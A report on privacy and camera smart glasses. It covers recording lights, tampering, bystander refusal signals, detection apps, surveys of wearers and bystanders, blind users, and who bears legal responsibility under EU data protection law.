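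The best limit would be to require the consent of the person being recognised. Each contact would choose whether to appear in a particular wearer's gallery and could withdraw at any time, at which point the app would delete their embedding from the wearer's phone. Most friends and relatives of a blind person would probably agree, so the rule would preserve most of the benefit. It would work less well where people are not free to refuse, as when a controlling partner demands consent. It would also fail if the provider enrolled people by default and left them to find the setting to opt out, as Meta did when it began to use Europeans' conversations with its assistant for AI training.

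Limits on whom the glasses can recognise depend on who controls the gallery of faces. If the gallery is on the phone, the wearer ultimately controls it. The researcher who added a face to Meta's app by hand needed some technical skill, but did not need to be that person's contact on Instagram. A provider could prevent this by keeping the gallery on its own servers and adding only people who had agreed, but it would then receive the face or the embedding of everyone the wearer looked at. Deleting the picture and keeping only the embedding would not make this data anonymous, because an embedding is designed to recognise someone again. A sealed server could in principle enforce the limit without letting the provider see the faces.

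However the official app is designed, it cannot control what a wearer does with a saved photo. Even Google's face redaction leaves saved photos unmasked, and a wearer could upload one to a face search engine. The company that runs the search engine decides whose faces are in its gallery and whether people can have theirs removed.

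## Recording lights, refusal signals and other protections for bystanders

People can turn away from a camera, or ask its owner to stop, only if they know it is filming them. Makers of camera glasses mostly rely on a recording indicator, a light or sound that tells bystanders the device is capturing. An indicator has to pass four tests to be of any use:

- Be seen: a bystander has to notice the signal from where they are, in whatever light there is, while thinking about something else.
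- Be understood: they have to know that it means a camera is running.
- Be truthful: the signal has to be on whenever the camera is, so that its absence also means something.
- Leave time to object: the bystander needs a chance to turn away or speak up before the recording is finished.

A failure on one test can cancel success on the others. If half of the people in view notice a light, 60% of those know what it means, and half of those have time to react, then 15% can protect themselves. A light so bright that everyone noticed it would raise that figure to 30%, but the figure would fall back to 15% if the glasses left the light off during half of the camera's uses. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured all four rates for any pair of glasses.

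### Noticing the light

The most useful experiment on whether people notice recording lights used laptop webcams. In 2015, Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues found that only 45% of participants noticed the webcam's light come on while they were working on the computer, and only 5% while they were doing a task on paper in front of it. A new on-screen warning raised the figures to 93% and 59%.

The percentages don't carry over to glasses. A person talking to the wearer is already looking at the wearer's face, which should help them notice the light, but someone walking past has only a second or two and may not know the glasses contain a camera. But the experiment shows that people miss a light directly in front of them when their attention is elsewhere, and that a more prominent signal helps a great deal.

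In September 2021, as soon as Facebook and Ray-Ban had released their first camera glasses, Ray-Ban Stories, the Irish and Italian data protection authorities jointly questioned the "very small" recording light. They pointed out that nobody had shown them comprehensive field tests of it. CNIL noted the same lack of field tests in June 2026.

Meta enlarged the light after the Irish criticism, according to Nicolaus (2026), in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) gives the diameter as 2 millimetres, up from 0.9, and adds that the new light blinks. The new light has almost five times the area, but at five metres it is only a little wider than a single stroke of the smallest letters a person with normal sight can read. People will notice such a small dot only if it is much brighter than its surroundings, which is difficult to achieve in daylight.

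Two German authorities inspected the larger light and reached opposite conclusions. The Federal Network Agency enforces a law against objects that look ordinary but are intended for secret recording, so it had to decide whether people can tell when the glasses are filming. It examined several models at various distances and under different lighting, and concluded that a bystander could clearly tell from up to five metres away. The agency would not show Nicolaus its inspection records and had no plans to publish them.

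Hamburg's data protection authority found that the recording light's visibility depended heavily on distance, angle and surrounding light. According to PPC Land, the investigators considered it essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and useful only to people who stood close and looked straight at the frame. *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* (Carey, 2026) reports that the authority's head, Thomas Fuchs, had already told the broadcaster ARD that the light was too faint in normal daylight.

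An inspector knows where the light is and waits for it to come on, so such a test can show that a light is visible but not that people notice it. This may explain part of the disagreement, though daylight probably matters more. A better test would be to film people who do not expect it, with an ethics board's approval, and ask them afterwards what they noticed. Hamburg's result is still the more informative of the two, because passers-by will be even less likely to notice a light that investigators struggled to see when they were looking for it.

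### Knowing what it means

A small white light on a pair of glasses could mean that the battery is charging or a call is coming in. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer quoted in EPIC's *Daily Beast* (2023), doubted that bystanders would notice such signals, "much less know what the signal is indicating". People constantly hear pings and see small lights from other people's devices, and have good reason to ignore nearly all of them.

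In summer 2026, Meta began a campaign on billboards and social media to explain the recording light. On the first billboard, in Los Angeles, Meta wrote that "the light lets everyone around you know" when the wearer captures a moment. The Irish and Italian regulators had asked in 2021 for an information campaign. Advertising can teach people what a signal means, as it has with other warning signs, but it also teaches them to relax when the light is off, which is good advice only if the light is on whenever the camera is.

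Blind bystanders also can't see a recording light. Shahram Izadi, who leads Google's work on glasses, suggested to CNN that a blind person's own glasses might one day alert them when someone nearby has a recording light on, according to KSL. Blind people would have to buy camera glasses themselves to get this warning.

### When the camera is on and the light is off

Hamburg's investigators compared how the light behaves in the first two generations of Ray-Ban Meta glasses:

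| What the wearer does | First generation (2023) | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo | Bright flash of about a second | Light on |
| Records a video | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright |
| Asks the assistant about the surroundings | Dim glow | Light off |

The second generation has the clearer signal for video, because its light goes completely dark between flashes and so stands out more. But it gives no signal when a wearer asks the assistant to look at something, even though the camera takes a picture.

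Meta made this choice deliberately, distinguishing "active capture", in which the wearer saves a photo or video, from AI features that help the wearer in the moment. It argues that a person in a restaurant may want to know about a photo because the wearer could share it, but that a wearer translating a menu does not mean to keep a picture of anyone. Meta also worries that people would stop noticing the light if it blinked during every conversation with the assistant. For AI features that leave the light off, it promises steps such as removing key identifying information.

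The worry that people will get used to the light is reasonable, but it applies mainly to long sessions. If a wearer asks fifty questions a day and the light comes on for three seconds each time, it is on for two and a half minutes in total, which seems too little to make anyone stop noticing it. Meta's concern fits a half-hour live session better, and even then a light that blinked throughout would correctly show that the camera was in use.

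Meta's distinction also reflects only the wearer's intentions. The light comes on when the wearer saves a photo, even though the photo may never leave their phone. When the wearer asks the assistant a question, the picture goes to Meta's servers, but on the newer glasses the light stays off. Bystanders therefore can't tell from the light whether Meta receives a picture of them, and contractors in Nairobi have reviewed pictures that wearers sent to the assistant.

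The gap would grow if Meta released the "super sensing" glasses it is testing. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the prototype records sound continuously and takes a photo every few seconds, which at one every five seconds would be 7,200 in ten hours. Executives have discussed leaving the light off, though the plans could change. According to the report, neither Meta nor the wearer would be able to view the raw footage afterwards. That would reduce the harm from leaks and posting, but with the light off, bystanders would have no way of knowing that the glasses were recording what they said.

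### Tampering and the companies' response

An indicator can also be wrong because the wearer has tampered with it. 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who, in October 2025, was offering to disable the light for a fee and had a growing list of customers around the United States. Meta's terms already prohibited the modification.

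Meta's glasses already refused to start recording when someone covered the light. In July 2026 Meta released an update that also shuts off the camera if the glasses detect that someone has damaged or tampered with the light. It began removing advertisements for services that disable the light from Facebook Marketplace and threatened sellers with bans and legal action. On 27 August it announced that the camera would also stop if someone covered the light during a recording, according to *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026).

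By the start of September, Meta had disabled the cameras on thousands of pairs of smart glasses that had been tampered with. Meta estimated that wearers had tampered with fewer than one in a thousand of all the glasses it has sold, according to *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026). Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, called the effort to stop tampering "a bit of a cat and mouse game" and did not expect it to end.

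The estimate can include only tampering that Meta's software detects. Hamburg's investigators reported in September that they had got past some of the protections, though Meta had fixed at least one weakness by then. A small share of wearers can also affect many people. If 5,000 of them each filmed ten strangers a week, they would film 2.6 million people a year. The number of altered glasses is a poor measure of covert filming, because a wearer whose targets never notice the light has no reason to tamper with it.

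Google has built similar protection into its glasses from the start. The light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery, and sensors are designed to block recording if someone covers or tampers with the light. In July eWeek noted that Google had not explained which uses of the camera would turn on the light. In its November announcement, Google tied the light to saved pictures, much as Meta does, and relied on face redaction to protect bystanders when the wearer asks Gemini a question.

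Google backs up the recording light with rules for wearers, app developers and advertisers. Pogorelec reports that wearers must agree not to record people without permission or in sensitive places, and that Google may disable their glasses if they break the terms. Google's app store bans apps that change how the light behaves, livestream to social media from the glasses' camera or identify faces in real time. Google's advertising and shopping services refuse products that hide or disable recording lights. The rule against recording people without permission will be the hardest to enforce, because Google must first learn of a violation and the person filmed seldom knows whose glasses recorded them.

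Software checks of this kind run on a device held by the person they are meant to restrain. An Apple patent application published in August describes a different approach, in which a protected audio processor plays a sound during capture and a separate protected microphone confirms that the sound was audible. This would make the signal harder to fake, though a wearer who fully controls the hardware may still find a way around it.

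### Time to object

The glasses finish taking a photo almost as soon as the light comes on, so a bystander who sees the light and understands it can only ask the wearer to delete the picture, and cannot check whether they did. A light that came on three seconds before the picture would give people time to turn away, but it would also spoil many of the quick, hands-free photos that people buy the glasses for. No large manufacturer has adopted this delay.

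Video leaves more time to object, since a clip can last up to three minutes, but someone still has to confront the wearer. EFF notes that this can easily become awkward. Schroeder told CNN that a person may not feel safe asking a stranger to stop, and a worker may not want to challenge the boss. Women filmed by pick-up artists are in an especially weak position, because an objection may be the reaction the man wants to post.

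### Signals that Europe's regulators propose

On 13 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a statement on smart glasses. Its chair, Anu Talus, called for warnings that are reliable and hard to ignore, such as bright lights, sounds, voice activation, phone notifications and distinctive designs. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the eight-page text as preliminary and not binding on any company. The statement names no manufacturer and leaves the details to future industry standards.

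| Signal | Seen or heard | Understood | Truthful | Time to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter light | Better in daylight, but only from the front | After a public campaign | If it covers every use of the camera | None for a photo |
| Sound | From any side, including by blind people, but not in a loud bar | A shutter click is familiar | If the wearer cannot mute it | None for a photo |
| Spoken command | Only within earshot | By people who know the language | If no button can start the camera | A moment before capture |
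| Phone alert | By people with a suitable phone | Can explain itself in words | If it reports recording as well as presence | Yes, if it arrives early |
| Distinctive frame | From across a room | Once people know the design | Shows that there is a camera, but not whether it is on | Yes, before any capture |

For about two decades, phones sold in Japan and South Korea have made a shutter noise that their owners cannot normally turn off, to discourage covert pictures. Meta argues that a shutter sound loud enough for people nearby would not be practical on glasses. The speakers in the frame point at the wearer's ears, so Meta would probably have to add another one, and a click at the start of a video would not warn anyone who walks into view a minute later. These drawbacks are real, but they are weaker reasons to reject a sound for photos.

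Voice activation protects bystanders only if there is no other way to start the camera, which would mean removing the button on the frame. Even then, a man who wants to film a woman covertly could give the command before he is close enough for her to hear it.

Distinctive frames are the protection bystanders are most likely to notice in time, because they can keep their distance before anyone records anything. Google Glass had this advantage by accident. Manufacturers have the least interest in this option, since the glasses' ordinary look is a large part of their appeal. Distinctive frames would also single out blind wearers, who may not want to advertise that they rely on the device.

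### Gestures and privacy markers

Another group of designs lets people refuse without speaking to the wearer. In 2018, Marion Koelle and colleagues explored hand gestures for accepting or objecting to smart glasses' cameras. If the software recognised a refusal, it could blur the person or delete the picture. People have to know about the camera to make the gesture, so gestures share the weaknesses of recording lights. The device also has to capture and analyse people before it can recognise that they object.

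A marker can work even if the person wearing it doesn't notice the camera. In 2007 Jeremy Schiff and colleagues presented "respectful cameras", which recognised hats or vests of a particular colour and covered the wearers' faces. Those cameras belonged to organisations that wanted to honour the markers, but a stranger's glasses may not honour them. The system would also have to find the marker in every frame, and it would repeatedly miss some, as face-masking systems do in long videos. Most people probably wouldn't wear a coloured hat every day to keep out of strangers' pictures, and those who did would reveal their objection to everyone, including people who might film them because of it.

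Any refusal signal that cameras must obey also protects people whom the public has an interest in recording. If police officers could wear such a marker, they could prevent the kind of recording that Steve Mann defended, in which ordinary people film those in authority.

Markers on places avoid several of these problems. In 2014 Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed that objects and rooms carry signals that specify what devices may record. For example, a code on a changing-room door could switch off the camera of any glasses brought through it. Nobody has to register or wear anything, and the building's owner decides once for everyone. Google is researching location-based limits for its glasses, but Juston Payne, the product's manager, warned that a wearer might get round them by taking the phone offline. Such limits could also require Google to know where the wearer is. A code on the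 door would need no location record, though the manufacturer would still have to build glasses that obey it.

### I-Pic and broadcast preferences

In 2016 Paarijaat Aditya and colleagues presented I-Pic, which lets a person's phone refuse on their behalf. The person chooses in advance when others may photograph them, perhaps allowing it among friends and refusing it at the gym. The system then works roughly like this:

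1. The person's phone announces its presence over short-range radio.
2. A camera that supports I-Pic picks up the announcements when it takes a picture, and computes a face embedding for each face in view.
3. The system compares these embeddings with those of the people who announced themselves. It uses secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method in which two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data.
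4. If a face matches someone who has refused, the camera hides it.

Because the comparison is encrypted, the photographer does not receive the bystander's reference face, and the bystander's side does not receive the picture. This protection matters because an ordinary list of people who refuse photographs would itself be a face database. The team concluded that phones of the time could run the system without using too much energy.

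I-Pic protects a bystander only if both the bystander and the camera use it. If 10% of the cameras around a person support it, signing up protects that person from one camera in ten. If 10% of people also sign up, the system covers about 1% of encounters between a person and a camera. Neither side gains much by joining early, and someone who has paid to disable his recording light will not choose glasses that honour refusals. Meta, which makes more than four in five pairs of smart glasses, could solve much of the coverage problem by building such a system into every pair.

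I-Pic also requires people who want to stay out of pictures to share more about themselves than others do, because they have to supply reference images of their own face and carry a phone that signals its presence to strangers. Masking everyone by default, as Google plans for questions to Gemini, requires no data from bystanders. A system like I-Pic would then be more useful for letting friends who want to appear in a picture identify themselves.

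European regulators endorsed related ideas in 2014, according to CNIL. "Privacy proxies" would manage a person's choices with nearby sensors, and "sticky policies" would attach the rules to the data. A refusal could then stay with a photo after the wearer shared it, as long as the next app respected the refusal. The regulators also recommended random radio identifiers to prevent anyone from tracking a device from place to place. Any system that makes bystanders' phones broadcast a preference needs that protection.

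### Apps that detect glasses

Detection apps work without the wearer's agreement. Yves Jeanrenaud, a German professor, wrote Nearby Glasses, a free open-source app that notifies people when Meta's glasses are near. Hong reports that it had more than 100,000 downloads on Google's app store by August 2026. Bluetooth devices regularly send short messages so that other devices can find them, and many of these messages contain a code for the manufacturer. The app scans for the codes of companies that make camera glasses.

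A manufacturer's code shows that a device is nearby, but not who has it or whether its camera is on. Another product from the same company, such as a virtual reality headset, can also set off an alert. Jeanrenaud calls the app "still an imperfect approach". A manufacturer could also change the messages in an update so that the app no longer recognised them.

More sales would make the alerts less useful. If one person in 200 wore camera glasses, the chance of at least one pair in a train carriage with 100 passengers would be

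1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If each wearer's camera were on 1% of the time, about 99 in 100 detected pairs would not be filming when the phone buzzed. Most users would soon switch the alerts off. Google has explored a notification system and told CNN that avoiding such spam is difficult. Payne added that an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" because it leaves people wondering what to do next.

Glasses could give bystanders better information by sending a warning to their phones. The Berlin Group, an international working group of privacy regulators, suggested in 2015 that very small devices broadcast a signal to make up for the lack of visible cues. Glasses could broadcast over Bluetooth that their camera is on, using a random identifier that changes often, and nearby phones could display the warning in their owners' languages or read it aloud, so that blind people could use it too. This would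 need a common standard, manufacturers willing to include assistant use in the signal, and the same protection against tampering as the light.

Even an accurate alert could harm some people who wear glasses. If an app tells passengers in a train carriage that somebody has camera glasses, they may confront whoever looks most likely to be wearing them. That person may be blind and using the glasses to have a station sign read aloud, or may be wearing glasses with no camera.

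## What wearers and bystanders accept and trust

In 2013, while Google was still testing Glass, researchers asked café customers in one city what they thought of a mock-up of camera glasses. *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) describes 12 sessions in eight cafés. One researcher sat working in the mock-up, a video headset with a dummy camera attached, while another interviewed customers, 31 in all.

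Eleven of the 31 participants had not particularly noticed the headset, although the researchers had mostly approached people who seemed likely to have seen it. Sixteen were indifferent to having such a device nearby, 12 reacted negatively and one positively. Ten saw little difference from a phone, and several already expected cameras to record them in public. Those who saw a difference mentioned how subtle the glasses were, how easily they could record and how few people had them. One student wondered, "Does it blink?" Participants were also interested in being asked permission and in devices that block recording.

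The counts are rough because the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews and left out people who were absorbed in a laptop or a conversation. The study's strength is that people reacted to a device in the same room, though not to an actual recording. Some people may have been indifferent because they knew little about the subject. One engineer said he would be more bothered if he had "really researched privacy issues".

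### How far apart wearers and bystanders are

*Mind the Gap* is the most detailed comparison of wearers and bystanders. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the University of Utah presented it at the CHI conference in April 2026. They surveyed 525 people in mainland China, recruiting 293 bystanders through university mailing lists and 232 wearers through enthusiast groups and brand forums. After reading a short introduction to camera glasses and their recording lights, participants rated six scenes on seven-point scales, the wearers as the person filming and the bystanders as someone nearby.

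The "wearers" group included people who were only thinking of buying a pair, and just 23% of the group, about 54 people, had ever used one. More than 80% of all participants had a university degree.

Bystanders' concern averaged 5.07 points and wearers' 4.59. Bystanders worried most about a gym full of strangers (5.46) and a hospital (5.26), but those were not the scenes where the two sides disagreed most about the risk:

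| Scene | How much more concerned bystanders were, in points |
|---|---|
| Private party with friends | 0.79 |
| Shopping mall among strangers | 0.72 |
| Street with travel companions | 0.51 |
| Gym among strangers | 0.42 |
| Work meeting; hospital | No significant difference |

Wearers evidently understood that people might object to a camera in a gym, but they were not willing to do much about it. The gaps between the protection bystanders wanted and the protection wearers offered were widest there, at 1.04 points for limits on sharing the recording, 0.98 for explaining what it contained and 0.81 for asking for consent first. Wearers rated filming in a gym as slightly reasonable, at 4.17 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. At a party or in a mall, though, wearers may not realise that anyone minds.

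The researchers call these gaps structural, which is a strong word for differences of this size. Overall concern differed by 0.48 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so many wearers were more worried than many bystanders. The team also compared the two groups on five kinds of information and five protective measures, and across all the scenes only prior consent and control over sharing differed significantly. These two matter a great deal to bystanders, however, because they determine whether a recording exists and who sees it.

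Wearers who knew the glasses better were less concerned, while bystanders were worried however much they knew. This could mean that using the glasses makes people less sensitive to other people's objections, or that people who were never very concerned are more likely to buy them. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right.

### The remedies each side prefers

Neither side thought much of the recording light. Only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers considered it sufficient, so the people who would be using it were, if anything, the less satisfied group. They disagreed more about what to add:

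| Addition to the light | Bystanders in favour | Wearers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| A sound | 72% | 59% |
| A more visible light | 61% | 47% |
| A notification on bystanders' phones | 41% | 25% |
| The wearer telling people | 35% | 60% |

Bystanders preferred automatic signals from the device, while wearers liked telling people themselves. Telling people is polite, but it depends on the wearer remembering and wanting to do it.

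In a second study, the team paired ten experienced users of camera glasses with ten researchers and designers and asked them to rate twelve protections. Nobody took part as a bystander, so the ratings reflect what users and experts think would work. Both groups gave their highest privacy scores to software that switches off recording in sensitive places (6.0 out of 7 from users and 6.8 from researchers). They disagreed about a ring of lights around the lens, which users scored 5.7 and researchers 3.9.

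Their choices also depended on the place. For public spaces, 80% chose the ring of lights, and no user chose hand gestures that tell the camera to stop. For gyms and changing rooms, 60–70% chose the automatic shutdown. Users rated a system that asks each bystander's permission by phone 5.8 for privacy but only 2.6 for ease of use, since a wearer at a tourist site might have to ask a hundred people.

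Several participants objected to any remedy that leaves bystanders to protect their own privacy. One user described gestures as "transferring the burden to the victim". Another asked what use it was to know about a recording they could not stop. The researchers propose a combination of visible signals in the street, negotiation at work and automatic limits in sensitive places. They have not built or tested such a system, and it would have to recognise each kind of place reliably.

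### Surveys and interviews in Europe

CNIL commissioned a larger and more representative survey in France, for which the polling firm Toluna questioned 2,128 adults online in January 2026 (Potéreau and Gouttefangeas, 2026, *Les Français et les lunettes connectées*). Only 9% had ever tried smart glasses and 1% owned a pair. Another 36% wanted a pair, ranging from 64% of men aged 25 to 34 to 12% of women aged 65 and over.

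Among respondents, 41% expected to feel distrustful near a wearer, 30% curious and 24% uneasy. Women were more likely than men to expect a negative reaction. 86% would mind if someone filmed or photographed them with the glasses without telling them, and 81% thought this was more likely to happen with glasses than with a phone.

When the pollsters asked people who had heard of smart glasses what came to mind, 2% mentioned intrusion or private life. Later, 67% of all respondents agreed that the glasses pose a privacy problem. The worry is probably real, but people seem to express it mainly when someone else brings up the camera, and most French adults have yet to meet a wearer.

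In Germany, a survey for Bitkom found that 43% of people aged 16 and over had used smart glasses or would like to. However, 76% did not want other people's glasses to record them, and 82% thought it important that the glasses clearly show when they are recording. Bitkom is an industry body that prefers better design and information to bans, so the finding that most people want clear marking supports its position. But the French results, which came from a regulator, were similar.

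Many people are open to using the glasses but object to others recording them. In Germany, 43% and 76% add up to 119%, so at least 19% must hold both views, assuming that the same people answered both questions. The same calculation for France gives at least 22% who want a pair but would mind a wearer filming them unannounced, which is more than half of the French people who want one. The two views can be consistent, because these people may be happy to use glasses that show everyone when they are recording.

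Interviews give a better idea of why people want the glasses. In October, the European Data Protection Board published *The connected gaze*, an expert study by Bruna (2026), a sociologist at the University of Paris-Nanterre. It draws on interviews with seven users and 15 non-users between March and August 2026. Most of the users came from social media groups about the glasses, so they were probably keener than the average owner.

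Users valued filming what they saw without stopping to take out a phone. One, who had forgotten the glasses on a beach walk, was frustrated that a phone could not share quite the same view. Younger interviewees liked the immersive videos the glasses produce for Instagram and TikTok, including videos of dull work such as stocking supermarket shelves. Non-users had mixed feelings about filming to gather evidence, and Bruna places them "between resistance and regret".

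### Whether a promise of local processing earns trust

Makers of camera glasses could advertise that pictures are "processed on your device". Neither the French pollsters nor the Chinese researchers tested how people respond to this claim, but the French survey gives some idea of how many people it might reassure. As Biéri (2026), in *How do the French view smart glasses?*, reports, respondents chose their two biggest worries from a list:

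| Worry | Chosen by | Could local processing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures taken without consent | 57% | No |
| AI used to fake pictures or videos | 37% | Hardly |
| Theft or leaks of data from the glasses | 34% | Partly |
| Face recognition of people the wearer meets | 26% | Hardly, since it can run on a phone |
| Routine sending of data to the maker's servers | 26% | Yes |
| Profiling the wearer for advertising | 12% | Partly |

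The low figure for servers suggests that people think first about what the wearer will do, which a promise about processing does not cover. It does not mean that the other 74% are happy to have their pictures uploaded, because each person had only two choices.

To measure the effect of the claim, researchers could show identical glasses to two randomly chosen groups, with the claim on only one group's packaging, and compare how far each group trusts the glasses. They would also need to ask whether people think "your device" includes the phone, and whether they think the claim rules out the app uploading a copy later, the app sending the company a written summary, or the wearer posting the video. The claim can be true even if the phone does the processing and the other three things happen. If many people thought the claim ruled out the wearer posting the video, the label would be making them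 trust the wearer because of a fact about the company.

Wearers have some reason to care where their footage is processed and some means of checking. Most of the ten wearers in Wang and Zhang's study, for example, wanted to hide the security codes on their bank cards. A wearer can partly test whether the model is local by going offline to see if it still works. Bystanders have no such test, because neither the glasses nor the recording light shows where the model runs, and even the signed proof from a sealed cloud server goes to the wearer's phone.

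If one in ten pairs of camera glasses processes every picture locally, a bystander who can't tell them apart has to give each pair a 10% chance of doing so. A manufacturer that accepts weaker answers for the sake of privacy therefore earns no extra trust from bystanders, although buyers may reward it. Bystanders could rely on local processing only if nearly all glasses used it, or if they could recognise the ones that did. One researcher interviewed for *Mind the Gap* saw the same problem with automatic blurring, because the person in the picture doesn't know about it and still feels uncomfortable.

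The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) notes that people may object to a recording even when the glasses are obvious, and may become less spontaneous around them.

### Blind and low-vision people on both sides of the camera

The benefit to disabled people is the least disputed argument for the glasses. In the French survey, 78% agreed that the glasses are useful for some people with impaired sight or hearing, more than agreed with any other statement, and 6% disagreed. The EDPB mentions spoken assistance and hazard warnings. One of Bruna's interviewees, a former podiatrist, said it is useful for people with impaired sight to have AI describe what is in front of them.

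Without a cloud assistant, a blind wearer often has to rely on another person. Reading a bank letter or a test result may mean handing it to a neighbour, who knows the wearer and will remember its contents. An assistant can offer more privacy than that, as well as independence, even if it runs on a company's server. Local processing would be better still, as long as its answers are accurate.

Blind wearers also risk sharing things they cannot see in their pictures, which sighted wearers can usually avoid. "I am uncomfortable sharing what I can't see", by Taslima Akter and colleagues (2020), is a study of camera-based aids. A blind person who photographs a medicine bottle cannot check whether the picture also shows a letter on the table or a child in the doorway. Software on the phone could check for such things and warn the wearer before sending the picture.

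Bystanders might be more tolerant if they knew why someone was wearing a camera. Denning and colleagues suggested that people may react differently to a device presented as an aid for impaired memory or vision. But most of today's aids look the same as everybody else's glasses, so a blind wearer may have to explain a disability to strangers before they become more tolerant. General advice can also be hard on blind wearers. CNIL recommends that wearers turn off their glasses wherever people have to turn off their phones, and avoid using them in places where others do not expect them. It makes no exception for people who need the glasses to find their way.

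Surveys of the general public don't reliably show which warnings blind bystanders need. When the French respondents who wanted a warning had to choose one kind, 29% chose a light and 18% a sound. If 2% of them were blind and all of those chose sound, they would account for only two points of the 18. In China, where people could pick several additions to a light they already knew about, bystanders chose sound far more often than any other addition. A sound would help blind people but not deaf people, which is a good reason to combine signals, as 26% of the French respondents preferred. *Mind the Gap* acknowledges that its samples may under-represent people with disabilities.

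### What people say and what they do

Shipments of AI glasses more than doubled in the first half of 2026, but sales measure only what buyers want, and most people are not buyers. A 2024 Monash University survey of more than 1,000 Australians found that owners thought the glasses improved their self-image and social ties, while non-users feared privacy breaches and social disruption, according to *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*. The growth in shipments may therefore not mean that people care less about privacy than they tell pollsters.

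In the French figures, 36 people wanted a pair for every person who owned one, so ownership could rise more than thirtyfold before the makers had to persuade any of the 62% who did not want one.

Privacy was also a minor reason for not wanting the glasses. Of those who did not want a pair, 65% had no use for one, 49% found them too expensive and 22% doubted that their personal data would be safe. The list of reasons did not include making other people uncomfortable, so the survey does not measure how many people reject the glasses out of consideration for bystanders.

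There are signs that other people's disapproval influences wearers. In July, Bell (2026) reported in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* that online criticism was affecting whether people wore Meta's glasses at all. Sales figures don't capture this effect because they include glasses that people bought but don't wear. In September, Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins, privacy fears challenge tech’s next big bet* (2026) reported that privacy fears could slow adoption but had not stopped growth so far.

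It is harder to find out what bystanders do. In the Chinese survey, between 52% and 80% said they would avoid the camera, depending on the scene, and between 26% and 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. These respondents already knew that the glasses had a camera, whereas more than a third of the people interviewed in cafés in 2013 had paid no particular attention to a much odder-looking headset.

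Silence is therefore weak evidence of consent, even from people who have noticed the recording. In the professional setting, 35% of the Chinese respondents would simply have accepted it, compared with 10–15% elsewhere. The researchers suspect that relationships at work discourage people from resisting.

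## Who is legally responsible for the people filmed

Bystanders who stay silent have not necessarily agreed to be recorded, and in the European Union someone may have had a duty to inform them or ask them first. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places that duty on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. With camera glasses, the controller can be the wearer, the manufacturer, the company behind the assistant, or several of them jointly. Where the data is processed greatly affects whether a company is responsible, but has much less effect on whether the wearer is.

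### When the wearer is exempt

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. In its statement of 13 October 2026, the EDPB gives two examples of this household exemption: sharing a photo only with a relative or friend, and using the glasses for personal translation in a private context. The exemption ends when the wearer posts the video on a public social media account or uses the glasses for professional or political purposes. The wearer then has all the duties of a controller, including telling people about the recording.

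The Board relies on three rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, two of which concern publication. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish parish volunteer wrote about her colleagues on a web page, mentioning that one had injured her foot. In *Buivids* (2019), a Latvian man filmed officers in a police station and put the video on YouTube. The Court held in both cases that making personal data available to an indefinite number of people is not a private activity. It added in *Buivids* that such a video might count as journalism, which has legal exceptions, so the ruling does not prevent the recording of police that Steve Mann defended.

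The third case, *Ryneš* (2014), is the most relevant to on-device processing. František Ryneš, a Czech man whose windows had repeatedly been broken, fixed a camera to his house that also filmed the public footpath and the entrance opposite. The recordings went to a hard disk at home that only he could access. He gave them to the police, and one of the suspects complained about the filming. The Court held that filming a public space, even partly, was not a purely household activity, so the system fell outside the exemption even though the recordings were stored at home. It also said that protecting his family and home could be a legitimate reason for the filming.

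Filming a footpath all day is different from taking a holiday photo, and lawyers disagree about how far *Ryneš* applies to glasses. Hornung and Lurtz (2020), in *Rechtsfragen von Datenbrillen im Gesundheitsbereich*, a legal opinion on data glasses in health care, concluded that the household exemption usually does not cover private wearers. Hamburg's data protection authority is nearly as strict. According to PPC Land, the authority considers a commuter who can ask an assistant to analyse strangers more like the operator of a body-worn camera than a family photographer. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) reports that the authority concluded wearers generally may not record people outside their close family and friends.

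The Board is more lenient, at least in tone, and calls for case-by-case assessment. But its example of translation "in a private context" does not settle whether a request is exempt when a wearer asks about a street sign while somebody walks past. Wearers cannot be sure until a court rules on such a case. Poland's regulator, UODO, tells wearers that they are legally responsible for unlawfully collecting or sharing other people's data.

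### When the company is responsible

A wearer's exemption does not extend to the companies that supply the means of processing. To answer a wearer's question, the assistant's provider may analyse an image that includes other people, and the EDPB considers this a typical case in which the provider may be a controller. The company therefore needs its own legal basis for processing the passer-by's image and cannot rely on the wearer to inform the passer-by.

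The place of processing matters most here. If the model runs on the phone and the app sends nothing, the provider never handles the picture. But the Board's test is who determines the purposes and means of the processing, and a company can do that without seeing any data. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community in Finland could be jointly responsible for notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if it had no access to them.

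A bystander could try the same argument against a company that decides what an on-device assistant analyses and keeps. The argument would be stronger against software like Meta's NameTag, which was designed to store unrecognised faces on the phone, than against an ordinary camera app that leaves every choice to the wearer. The company could reply that it is not responsible for each use of a tool it sells, much as a maker of notebooks is not responsible for what people write in them. No court appears to have decided the question for glasses.

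| What happens | The wearer | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| A photo stays on the phone or goes to one friend | Usually exempt, though Hamburg doubts this for strangers | No role if it receives nothing |
| The phone answers a question about a picture | Exempt in a private context | Unsettled |
| The provider's servers answer it | Exempt in a private context | Controller |
| The provider also trains AI on it | Jointly responsible, in Hamburg's view | Jointly responsible |
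| The wearer posts the video publicly | Controller | Has separate duties if it runs the platform |

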